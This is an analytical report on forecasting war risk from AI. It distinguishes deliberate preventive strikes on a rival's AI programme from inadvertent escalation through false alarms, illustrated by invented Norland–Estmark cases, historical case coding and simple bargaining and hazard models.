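# Separating deliberate preventive war from inadvertent escalation when estimating AI's effect on war risk

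## Two different ways AI could lead to war

Researchers in international security discuss two ways artificial intelligence could cause a war between major powers. A government might attack a rival's AI programme, or the rival itself, because it fears the power the programme will bring. Or armed forces that rely on AI might turn an error or a misread signal into a war that no leader wanted. A forecaster can easily combine both into a single probability of "AI-related war". But a step that makes one kind of war less likely may not affect the other, or may even make it more likely, so anyone who builds or judges such a forecast needs to know how much each kind contributes to it.

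Two invented cases make the difference concrete. Both involve the same pair of nuclear-armed states, Norland and Estmark.

In the data-centre case, Estmark's leading AI company has begun to use its models to design their successors. Norland's intelligence service tells the cabinet that within two years Estmark may have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Ministers spend three weeks considering alternatives to an attack, including a treaty, but nobody can explain what would make Estmark comply once it had pulled ahead. The prime minister orders missile strikes on four data centres and the substations that power them. Estmark fires back at the launch sites, and the two countries are at war without any AI system having chosen a target or guided a missile.

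In the exercise case, nobody in Norland is thinking about AGI. Its air force has bought a fairly ordinary pattern-recognition program that scans satellite images and radio traffic for signs of an attack. Estmark runs its autumn exercise a little differently from the year before, with more missile launchers leaving their garages and less radio traffic. The program rates an attack as 94 per cent likely. The duty officers have seen it perform well for two years, so they pass the warning up without checking it. Norland sends its submarines to sea and its own launchers into the forests. Estmark's generals think Norland is preparing to strike and raise their alert level. A patrol boat's crew fires on a drone without orders, and Norland's navy sinks the boat. Four days later the two countries are at war, although neither government wanted one.

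The data-centre war belongs to the *deliberate pathway*, in which leaders choose to attack a rival's AI programme, or the rival itself, to stop or preserve a shift in power caused by AI. The exercise war belongs to the *inadvertent pathway*, in which a war grows out of an accident, a false alarm or a misread action, including errors that military AI causes or worsens.

### Fighting sooner and striking first

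Norland's missile strike on the data centres is a *preventive attack*, one made because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy describes preventive war as a strategy of using force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states". The immediate dispute between the two governments is secondary. The declining state fears that it will lose bargaining power, that the other side's demands will grow, and that it may have to fight anyway on worse terms. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy linked the strength of this motive to how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, and how likely they think a later war is.

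A shift in power can lead to preventive war even if one state does not overtake the other. Levy argues that limited shifts are most dangerous when they carry the rival across some threshold of military power. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the obvious example, but a railway can have the same effect. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the finished trans-Siberian line would let Russia move far more force into East Asia. Leaders should fear large, fast and permanent shifts most. If they believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, they believe it would cause a shift that is both large and permanent.

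The treaty that Norland's ministers dropped illustrates the *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because the side growing stronger cannot be trusted to keep it. Levy notes that formal theories of war treat this as one of only two or three ways rational states end up fighting.

A state launches a *preemptive attack* in the more urgent belief that the enemy is about to strike. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a state preempts because it would rather strike first than second, and attacks preventively because it would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the textbook example of preemption, and arguably the only clear case of a preemptive war in the preceding century. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive. Preventive wars are also uncommon, though less so than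 preemptive ones.

A leader considering preemption has to judge whether an enemy intends to use forces it already has, while a leader considering prevention has to forecast capabilities that nobody has built yet and judge the rival's intentions from general impressions of its regime or ambitions. The two motives can mix. RAND places them at two ends of a continuum, and the German leadership of 1914 felt both, fearing Russia's long-term growth and then wanting to strike first once the July crisis began. Official language is a poor guide to which motive applies, since the US government described its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive when it was preventive by the older definition.

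Preemption can fall on either pathway. If Norland's cabinet had believed the warning and fired first, that would have been a considered decision, but the war would still belong to the inadvertent pathway because it resulted from a false alarm.

### How a conflict escalates

Describing the exercise case requires a second set of terms. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The last part of the definition matters most because thresholds depend on the participants' perceptions, and one side may not know where the other has drawn them.

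*Deliberate escalation* means crossing such a line more or less knowingly, usually to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.

*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that the other sees as crossing a line, though the first side did not mean to cross it. In late 1950 United Nations forces pushed into North Korea, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the Americans had missed the message. For decades historians assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked the intervention. More recent work on Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south. If historians could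 misidentify the threshold for that long, a commander in the middle of a campaign is unlikely to identify it by instinct.

Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s, is the fullest treatment of the idea. It examines nuclear escalation as a by-product of ordinary fighting, rather than the result of "mindless accident" or anyone's preference for it. In Posen's scenario, as RAND recounts it, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for sound conventional reasons. Moscow, losing both its early warning and its ability to retaliate, might then fear a disarming nuclear strike and feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them.

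*Accidental escalation* comes from an event that leaders did not order, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Most real sequences contain more than one of these kinds of escalation. Norland dispersed its launchers on purpose but did not mean to threaten anyone, so that step was inadvertent. The patrol boat's shot was accidental. Norland's navy then sank the boat on purpose. That single step was deliberate escalation, but the war still belongs to the inadvertent pathway because the pathway depends on why the war began.

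Deliberate preventive war and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a government that is weighing an attack, but they do not work against inadvertent escalation because, as RAND argues, the people responsible do not realise that they are making a choice about escalation. Someone has to tell them so before threats can deter them. The remedies can also conflict, because measures that deter an enemy may raise the chance of an accident, and measures that build confidence may suggest an unwillingness to fight.

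### AI as the object of a war and AI as its instrument

AI plays quite different roles in the two cases. In the data-centre case, the war is fought over AI, as a prize or a threat. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the route to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. Possible targets include data centres, chip foundries, laboratories and power supply, as well as the models themselves and the people who build or fund them. An attacker could use missiles, sabotage, cyberattack or assassination. None of these attacks requires AI to take part in the fighting.

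A preventive attack can happen even if the AI is less powerful than the attacker fears. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-arranged nuclear forces, and that its coercive value against a nuclear state would therefore be limited. If he is right, Norland's cabinet fears something that will not happen. But Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress, and a cabinet can act on a false belief. Leaders' beliefs can also reduce the risk. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case attacking them would be self-defeating.

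In the exercise case, AI is a modest tool inside the armed forces. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets AGI aside and looks at programs built for one task, such as spotting missile launches. One weakness is that developers have to train a warning system on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. An adversary might also hack or fool the system, and operators may fall into *automation bias*, trusting it so much that they stop looking for its mistakes.

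The best-known precedent involved no machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the computer, or that a military confident in its software might have removed the officer altogether. He also says that awareness of the risks could make governments more careful, and that AI has entered nuclear systems too recently for anyone to measure its effect.

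An attack on an AI facility is not enough to show which pathway led to a war. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might bomb the other's data centres simply to weaken its economy. A state might also intend only one limited strike on a rival's AI programme but end up in a general war it did not want. Such a war is a *mixed case* because it has features of both pathways.

### The parts of a war-risk estimate

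An estimate such as "the risk of war over AI is 5 per cent" means very little unless it specifies which two states and what period it covers. The United States and China have different forces, fears and options from, say, India and Pakistan. The period matters because forecasters disagree about timing. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage forecast AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. A forecaster who shares Brundage's view will put much more of the risk of deliberate war into the next few years than one who shares Mueller's.

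The estimate also needs a definition of war. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was a preventive attack, but it did not lead to a war between the two countries. Someone who counts every strike will give a higher estimate than someone who counts only sustained fighting with, for instance, at least 1,000 battle deaths, and they may not notice that they are using different definitions.

The forecaster next needs a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A major war between nuclear-armed states has never happened, according to a RAND report excerpted by the news site OODA Loop. That does not make the risk zero, but the forecaster has to estimate it from related events, which differ for each pathway. For a deliberate strike, they include Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the occasions when a state held back, as the United States did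 while the Soviet Union and then China built the bomb. For an inadvertent war, they include false alarms like that of 1983 and the share of them that led to fighting. Mueller would presumably put that share close to zero, since he assumes that wars do not start by accident.

Finally, the forecaster turns the base rate, adjusted for present conditions, into a *hazard*: the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard *h*, the probability over *T* years is

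P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

so a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year gives about 4.9 per cent over ten years. A constant hazard is convenient and, for AI, probably wrong. Take an invented hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for seven years and then 2 per cent a year for three, as a rival nears some feared threshold. The ten-year total is about 7.2 per cent, but the first seven years contribute only 1.4 points of it. The deliberate pathway could well have this shape. The inadvertent pathway might peak earlier: Horowitz expects a period of hype in which users trust a new system more than it deserves, and better calibration as they gain experience.

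A *merged estimate* gives a single probability of AI-related war without breaking it down by pathway, which hides all of these choices. An estimate that separates the pathways needs different inputs for each.

| | Deliberate pathway | Inadvertent pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Object of the war; may never enter battle | Tool inside the armed forces; need not be close to AGI |
| Evidence | Leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress; what a strike could destroy and for how long | Where forces use AI; its error rates; how far crews trust it; each side's thresholds |
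| Base rates | Past chances for preventive attack, both taken and declined | Past false alarms and military incidents, and the share that led to war |
| Measures | Deterrence, protection of AI sites, reassurance | Clear thresholds, human checks on warnings, control of forces |

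## Deciding which pathway a war belongs to

A forecaster must decide which wars belong to each pathway before estimating a base rate for either, and existing lists of scenarios do not settle the matter. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists preventive, preemptive, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed nuclear war as separate classes, but accepts that one scenario may fit several. If a radar fault convinces a president that an attack is coming and he strikes first, the war is both preemptive and misinformed, and a forecaster who adds up the classes will count it twice.

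Three questions, taken in order, give each war a single class.

1. Did leaders authorise the first attack? If so, go to question 2. If a machine, a crew or a local commander acted without orders, skip to question 3.
2. Was the aim of the attack to stop or keep a shift in power caused by AI? Note the answer and go to question 3.
3. Would the war have happened if someone had corrected the error about current events in time? If not, the war belongs to the inadvertent pathway. If it would have happened anyway, or if there was no such error, the answer to question 2 decides: yes means the deliberate pathway, and no means a third class, wars over something else.

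"The first attack" means the first between the two states in the forecast. An "error about current events" can be a false alarm, a misread move, an accident that the other side believes was ordered, or a misjudged threshold. If Washington had understood in 1950 how far it could advance in Korea before China intervened, it might well have stopped short of that point, so the fighting between the two countries there counts as inadvertent. Question 3 covers only errors made before leaders ordered an attack. Later errors affect how far the fighting spreads, which needs a separate entry.

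### Two kinds of error

A war can be deliberate even when leaders start it because they misjudge a rival's future power. Germany's fear of Russia's growth in 1914 rested partly on such a mistake. RAND notes that the Germans overestimated how fast Russia was developing, and that their own military power was growing substantially faster than that of France, Russia's key ally. A war that a cabinet starts because it overestimates a rival's AI is also deliberate.

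A war can also be deliberate when it rests on a mistake about the present. Suppose spies report that a rival laboratory has finished training a far more capable model, when the training run actually failed. The war is still deliberate if the cabinet attacks because of the power it expects the model to bring.

A war is inadvertent if a state starts it in the false belief that it is under attack. In 1995, for example, a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russia like an incoming nuclear missile. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) divides nuclear wars mainly by whether a state knows it is striking first or believes it is retaliating. *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses "inadvertent" only for mistaken retaliation. This report's inadvertent pathway also includes unauthorised shots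 and misjudged thresholds, so figures from either paper need adjusting before they are applied to it.

One practical way to tell the errors apart is by how long they would take to correct. A second radar or a telephone call can disprove a false alarm within minutes, but a forecast about AGI may take years to disprove, and a call from the rival is unlikely to do so.

A bad outcome does not make a war inadvertent. Kapitonenko, in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, argues that a decision to fight was a mistake only if its expected value was negative given the information reasonably available at the time. Saddam Hussein lost his regime and his life because he defied the United States in 2003, but he would also have risked losing both by giving in. If Norland's attack on the data centres ended in disaster, a coder could not use that outcome to decide which pathway the attack belonged to.

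### Counting each war once

Each war gets one entry, under the cause that started it. A second field records whether the step to full war was intended. The forecaster chooses the threshold for "full war". This field is "intended" if the side that struck first meant to fight a full war, "risked" if leaders on either side knowingly accepted the danger of one, and "unintended" if none did.

The second field is necessary because the first use of a nuclear weapon and a full-scale war have different probabilities. As Baum and colleagues recount, Martin Hellman's 2008 model of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis multiplies four terms: the yearly rate of initiating events, the chance that one becomes a crisis, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this use becomes a full-scale war. There are no historical data on the last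 two steps, so Hellman tried values from 10 to 50 per cent for each. If the chance of the last step is 10 per cent, nine in ten first uses would stop short of full-scale war.

A war that begins with a false alarm may skip the last step. Barrett and colleagues leave it out of their model because the side that launches first thinks nuclear weapons are already in use. Such a war would usually be classified as both inadvertent and intended, because leaders order a full war in response to an attack that never took place.

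The most important mixed case is a limited strike that grows. Suppose Norland hits Estmark's data centres and announces within the hour that it will do nothing more. One of the substations it destroyed also powered an early-warning radar. Estmark's generals can no longer detect incoming missiles, so they assume a larger attack is coming and fire on Norland's missile bases. The war is deliberate, because Norland would not have attacked without its fear of AGI. The second entry, on the escalation, is "unintended", or "risked" if someone had told Norland's ministers that a limited strike could spread. A forecaster can then total the deliberate wars and still see how many grew beyond what the attacker planned.

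Such cases could make up much of the deliberate total. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are so obvious, whereas leaders may expect a limited action to be safer, bring smaller losses or be easier to hide. He also warns that a small war can turn into a big one.

### Preemption, pretexts and wars over something else

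A war that starts with a preemptive strike on a false warning is inadvertent, but if the warning was true, the war belongs to the same pathway as the attack that the strike prevented. Suppose Estmark learns that Norland's bombers are about to take off to attack Estmark's data centres, and destroys them on the runway. Estmark fired first, but the war is deliberate because it began with Norland's decision to stop Estmark's AI programme.

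How certain the attacker felt does not affect how a war is coded. The official American definition of a preemptive attack required "incontrovertible evidence" that the enemy was about to strike, but RAND considers that standard too narrow for most analysis. Coding is harder when the enemy had mobilised but not decided whether to attack. The coder then has to estimate how likely an attack was and can split the war between classes accordingly, for example 0.7 to one and 0.3 to another. The shares must add up to one so that the war still counts once.

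An accident can also serve as a pretext. Suppose an Estmark drone loses its signal and crashes into a Norland barracks. Estmark apologises within the hour and hands over the flight data. Norland's cabinet has had a plan to bomb the data centres for months, and it gives the order that night. The answer to question 1 is no, since nobody ordered the crash, but correcting the error would have made no difference. The coder then goes back and applies question 2 to Norland's attack, and the war counts as deliberate. Signs of a pretext include plans that predate the accident, a refusal to hear the explanation, and targets unrelated to the accident.

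The third class covers wars that began for another reason but in which AI sites come under attack. For example, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, and debris damaged another in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran had confirmed it was aiming at Amazon's cloud infrastructure, although a Georgia Tech article describes the intention behind the damage in Bahrain as less clear. Analysts interviewed by Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, connected the strikes with AI's growing strategic role. This evidence concerns the choice of targets in a war already under way for other reasons, so the war belongs to the third class.

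Mueller's example of a war over Taiwan would normally belong there too. It would move to the deliberate pathway if Beijing invaded mainly to keep the island's chip foundries from giving the United States a decisive lead in AI. The coder therefore needs evidence of why leaders went to war when they did, not just a list of damaged buildings.

### Brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, leaders knowingly raise the risk of a war that neither side wants, hoping the other side will give way first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, a later edition of the 1960 book). He imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other, since both would fall, but either can frighten the other by dancing on the loose gravel.

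Thomas Schelling compared brinkmanship to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. If one slips, it is hard to say whether anybody chose the fall. Schelling thought the element of chance had to come from outside the threatener's control. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott disagree in Hymans, Pauly and colleagues' *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a published debate among political scientists. They picture the cliff as a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, and has to decide what to do there. Similarly, a leader still has to choose whether to fire after an accident or a false alarm, often while angry or afraid.

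If they are right, someone chooses war in nearly every case, so asking whether anyone chose it will not separate the pathways. Question 3 avoids this problem because it concerns what leaders would have chosen if they had known the facts.

The code therefore depends on how the fighting starts. Suppose Norland flies bombers along Estmark's border to make Estmark halt a training run, and a collision leads to war. The quarrel was about AI, but nobody ordered an attack over it, so the war is coded as inadvertent and risked. If Norland instead bombs one data centre to show it is serious, the resulting war is coded as deliberate and risked.

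Formal models of brinkmanship differ over where the risk comes from. In Robert Powell's 2015 model a state sets the level of nuclear risk directly, as if turning a dial, without changing its chance of winning the conventional war. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, makes the risk depend on how long the fighting lasts. A defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which fixes its probability *p* of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to make its move, and the defender decides whether to fight. Once they are fighting, the war turns into a nuclear exchange at a hazard *n* and ends conventionally at a hazard of α/(p(1 − p)), where α scales how quickly conventional wars finish. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

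P(nuclear) = n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

With invented values of 0.2 a year for *n* and 0.5 for α, the probability is about 9 per cent if the two sides are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5). It drops to about 3.5 per cent if the defender is strong enough to win nine times in ten, because a lopsided war ends sooner and leaves less time for something to go wrong.

In this model, leaders choose a conventional war knowing that it could escalate to a nuclear exchange nobody chooses. A coder would therefore base the first field on their reason for fighting and enter "risked" in the second. The model is also a reason for coders not to infer too much from the size of an opening attack. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union may have crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully to avoid the nuclear risks of a long conflict. An attacker that strikes hard at a rival's AI programme might likewise be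 trying to keep the war short.

The model may fit an AGI crisis poorly, however, because it assumes that neither side values what is in dispute enough to deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike over it. A government that believes a rival's AGI threatens its survival might be willing to launch one.

### Five historical cases

None of these cases involved AI, so question 2 has to cover any shift in power, and "deliberate" here means preventive. Two of the five cases ended without a major war. A crisis like that could have led to any of several wars, and each possible war gets its own code.

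| Case | Main code | Alternative reading | Code on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914 | Deliberate, risked | Leaders lost control to military timetables | Inadvertent, unintended |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Something else, intended | Japan fought to escape decline | Deliberate, intended |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Something else, intended | Egypt was not about to attack | Inadvertent, intended |
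| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Deliberate, risked (US attack on Cuba) | War begins with a false alarm or a submarine | Inadvertent, risked |
| Sino-Soviet crisis, 1969 | Deliberate, risked (Soviet strike on nuclear sites) | Moscow was bluffing and a misreading starts the war | Inadvertent, risked |

The code for 1914 depends heavily on which historian the coder believes. On the old view, statesmen lost control to their mobilisation plans, which makes the war "inadvertent" and "unintended". The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked that view in an article that Hymans and colleagues discuss at length. He argued that Germany was not set on war, but that its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent one after weeks of strain, which Trachtenberg called "an abdication of control" as opposed to a loss of it. On his account, no error about current events explains the war,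 and the second entry becomes "risked". The first entry is "deliberate" if fear of Russia's growth drove the decision, as RAND's account suggests, and "something else" if Berlin was mainly backing Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated Trachtenberg's reading with him in 1991, and historians still have not settled the question.

Trachtenberg observed that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on a particular interpretation of July 1914. If his own interpretation is right, the inadvertent pathway loses its most famous example of a war between great powers.

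Writers disagree about how to classify Pearl Harbor because they trace Japan's motive back to different points. RAND treats the raid as opportunistic, which puts it in the third class: Japan wanted to cripple American power in the Pacific before the United States could use it to obstruct the conquest of Southeast Asia. But Japan wanted Southeast Asia for its oil, because an American embargo was about to halt its war in China, and some writers therefore call its offensive preventive. Mueller, too, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war. The same problem would arise if a government cut off from advanced chips went to war to seize a foundry. A coder should decide beforehand whether escaping an embargo counts as stopping a shift in power, and apply that decision to every case.

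The Six-Day War was preemptive, but it falls outside both pathways on the standard account. Israel attacked to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours, so it was not acting on a mistaken belief, and the dispute was not about a long-term shift in power. If Egypt had not been about to attack, Israel acted on a false belief and the war counts as inadvertent. The second entry is "intended" on either reading.

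The Cuban missile crisis belongs in both the deliberate and inadvertent columns. Baum and colleagues place it in both branches of their model, since an American invasion could have led to an intentional first strike, while the crisis also produced false alarms. RAND finds even the American option of attacking Cuba hard to label, because the threat was long-term, as in prevention, but the chance to remove it was closing fast, as in preemption. An attack would count as deliberate because its aim was to stop a shift in the nuclear balance. Accounts conflict over how close the Soviet submarine B-59 came to firing a nuclear torpedo, which affects how much weight to give the inadvertent entry but not its class. The second entry for both possible wars should be "risked", because Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as brinkmanship, and their estimates suggest that it came very close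 to the brink.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, and over the following months Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's young nuclear programme. Such a strike would have been preventive. Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered it or was bluffing to get Beijing to negotiate. If it was a bluff, war was more likely to start because nervous Chinese forces mistook a Soviet manoeuvre for the attack they had been told to expect. A war that simply grew out of the border fighting would belong to the third class.

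### Does the division mislead?

Kapitonenko rejects the distinction between accidental and intentional war. On this view, most wars come from leaders taking chances under uncertainty while their opponents do the same. The mistakes people later identify were often risky strategies that turned out badly, and the accidents were usually by-products of situations that rewarded risk-taking. In July 1914 governments issued ultimatums, mobilised and reaffirmed their alliances one step at a time, often defensively, until backing down was politically and strategically untenable. No single step in such a sequence is the decision to go to war, so sorting wars by whether someone intended them gives a false answer.

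This is a good objection to a single label, but it has much less force against two fields. The first field records whether the war needed an error about current events and, if not, whether leaders were attacking because of AI. It does not record whether anybody chose the war. The risk-taking that Kapitonenko describes goes in the second field, as "risked". Baum and colleagues use a similar arrangement for intentional first strikes. They distinguish a crisis, a proxy war and a direct war, then divide each by whether the escalation was intentional or inadvertent.

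Part of the objection still holds, because Question 3 concerns what would have happened without a particular error, and in a crisis full of patrols, alerts and ultimatums another error might have followed a week later. The answer then depends on how long a period the coder considers. The sensible choice is the forecast period. If the two states would probably have gone to war within it anyway, the error changed only the date, and the coder should classify the war by whatever would have caused it later. If that cause would have been another false alarm, the war stays on the inadvertent pathway.

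## Modelling the decision to strike a rival's AI programme

To estimate the risk of deliberate war, a forecaster needs some account of when leaders would choose to fight. Political scientists often start from the bargaining theory that James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. The theory is meant to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

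Suppose Norland and Estmark are arguing over something worth 1 to each of them. Norland would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever won. Norland can then expect 0.55 from a war and Estmark 0.35, so both do better under any deal that gives Norland between 0.55 and 0.65. The width of that range, 0.1, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so the range widens as those losses grow.

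Fearon argued that governments might still fight for two main reasons. They may have an incentive to misrepresent what they know about their own strength and resolve, or they may face a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several versions of the commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

The size and speed of a shift in power matter because a rising state can only concede what it has today. If Estmark grows stronger slowly, it can compensate Norland a little each year, and Norland risks little by waiting another year. If most of the change comes at once, Norland would want a very large concession now, possibly worth more than everything in dispute. Estmark could promise to concede the rest later, but by then Norland would be too weak to enforce that promise.

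Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies this problem to the United States, China and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. The United States could promise not to use ASI to force regime change in China, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work. One possibility is to write into the AI's specification that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, though the United States may not want to restrict itself so much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. However, a frightened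 rival needs the commitment before AGI arrives.

### A two-period model

Suppose two states, Norland and Estmark, contest a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who gets both prizes. Norland, the declining state, would win that war with probability *p*. It believes that with probability *q* its chance of winning will fall by *D* before the second period, and that otherwise it will stay at *p*. War would impose losses of *a* on Norland and *b* on Estmark, for a total of *c*.

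If Norland attacks now, it can expect

2p − a

If it waits, Estmark can offer it at most the whole of the first prize, worth 1. In the second period they bargain again, and by then both know how strong each side is. To give peace its best chance, assume that Norland gets the most Estmark would concede to avoid a war. That is Norland's chance of winning at that point plus Estmark's war cost, or p − qD + b on average. Waiting is therefore worth at most

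1 + p − qD + b

Norland attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

p + qD > 1 + c

With *p* = 0.7, *D* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, Norland attacks only if *q* exceeds 0.8. A cabinet that was 75 per cent sure its chance of victory was about to drop from 70 to 20 per cent would still wait. With nuclear-scale costs of *c* = 0.9 it never attacks, because the left side cannot exceed 1.2 and the right side is 1.9. (At that cost the formula can give Norland more than the whole second prize, but capping its share at 1 does not change the answer.)

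Other invented values show what drives the result.

| Norland's situation | p | D | c | Attacks if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Expects to lose any chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Much stronger today | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Evenly matched today | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Never |
| Nuclear-scale costs | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Never |

War costs can prevent an attack without reaching nuclear scale. In the basic case, a combined cost of 0.2 is enough to stop Norland from attacking, even if it is certain that it will decline.

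Norland's decision depends on its cabinet's estimate of *q*, so a forecaster who thinks the true figure is 0.3 cannot conclude that Norland will hold back. She has to estimate the chance that Norland's leaders will come to put *q* above 0.8 at some point in the forecast period. To do so, they would have to be very confident of at least two things. If ministers are 90 per cent sure that Estmark will build AGI in time and 85 per cent sure that AGI would shift power as much as they fear, *q* is only about 0.77.

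Two equal periods are a poor representation of a permanent shift. If the second period counts *F* times as much as the first, the condition becomes

p + FqD > 1 + c

With *F* = 5, the evenly matched Norland in the table attacks when *q* is above 0.24. In this version the weaker state can also attack, as Japan did in 1941. An attack is possible even at *c* = 0.9, if *p* is 0.7, *D* is 0.5 and *q* is above 0.48. But cities lost in a nuclear war would stay lost throughout the longer second period, so a forecaster who increases *F* should also increase *c*. If *c* grows in proportion to the total at stake, from 0.9 to 2.7, Norland again never attacks.

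### Whether the strike would work

The model's most important omission is whether a strike would succeed. A limited strike needs a different test because war in the model settles everything, whereas Norland's ministers in the data-centre case want only to stop one programme with a few missiles.

Let *s* be the share of the expected shift that the strike would prevent, *e* the chance that it leads to full war, and *L* what Norland would lose in that war. Ignoring the cost of the missiles and anything Estmark might offer to avoid being hit, Norland gains from striking if

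sqD > eL

With *q* = 0.9, *D* = 0.5 and a catastrophic *L* of 0.9, Norland should accept up to a 25 per cent chance of full war if the strike would prevent half of the shift, but at most 5 per cent if it would prevent only a tenth. Nuclear-scale losses ruled out a general war in the two-period model, but they do not rule out a limited strike. They limit how much risk of escalation the attacker will accept, and leaders can persuade themselves that the risk is small.

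*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes how a rival might decide to attack American AI facilities. The rival might expect a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons to stay limited. If it thought the attack could destroy enough to remove the American lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

To estimate *s*, a forecaster should compare the length of the delay a strike would cause with the size of the target's lead, not just count buildings. Delaney treats Chinese action as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. That might be enough if China was close behind and could use the time to catch up, but it would only postpone the shift if China was two years behind.

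The strike test also assumes that Norland's government has a single set of beliefs and that Estmark does nothing until it is struck. But Norland's ministers may disagree about all of the inputs, and Estmark might learn of the plan and attack first or move its computing underground. A probability from the formula therefore illustrates how the inputs combine, and small changes in them can shift the result from no strike to a probable one.

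### The conditions RAND identified

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), describes the decision to attack using four variables instead of a formula: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), quotes all four.

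The first three correspond roughly to *q* and *D*, to *s*, and to *c* or *eL*. The fourth is harder to map because it covers both a later war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, and the two-period model assumes that Estmark will use all of its new bargaining power. If Norland is 90 per cent sure that the shift is coming but thinks Estmark is only 50 per cent likely to exploit it, the figure to use for *q* is 0.45. Delaney gives a reason why a state might hold back. A decisive advantage would let the United States defeat China, but a confrontation could divert resources from explosive economic growth, sacrifice trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

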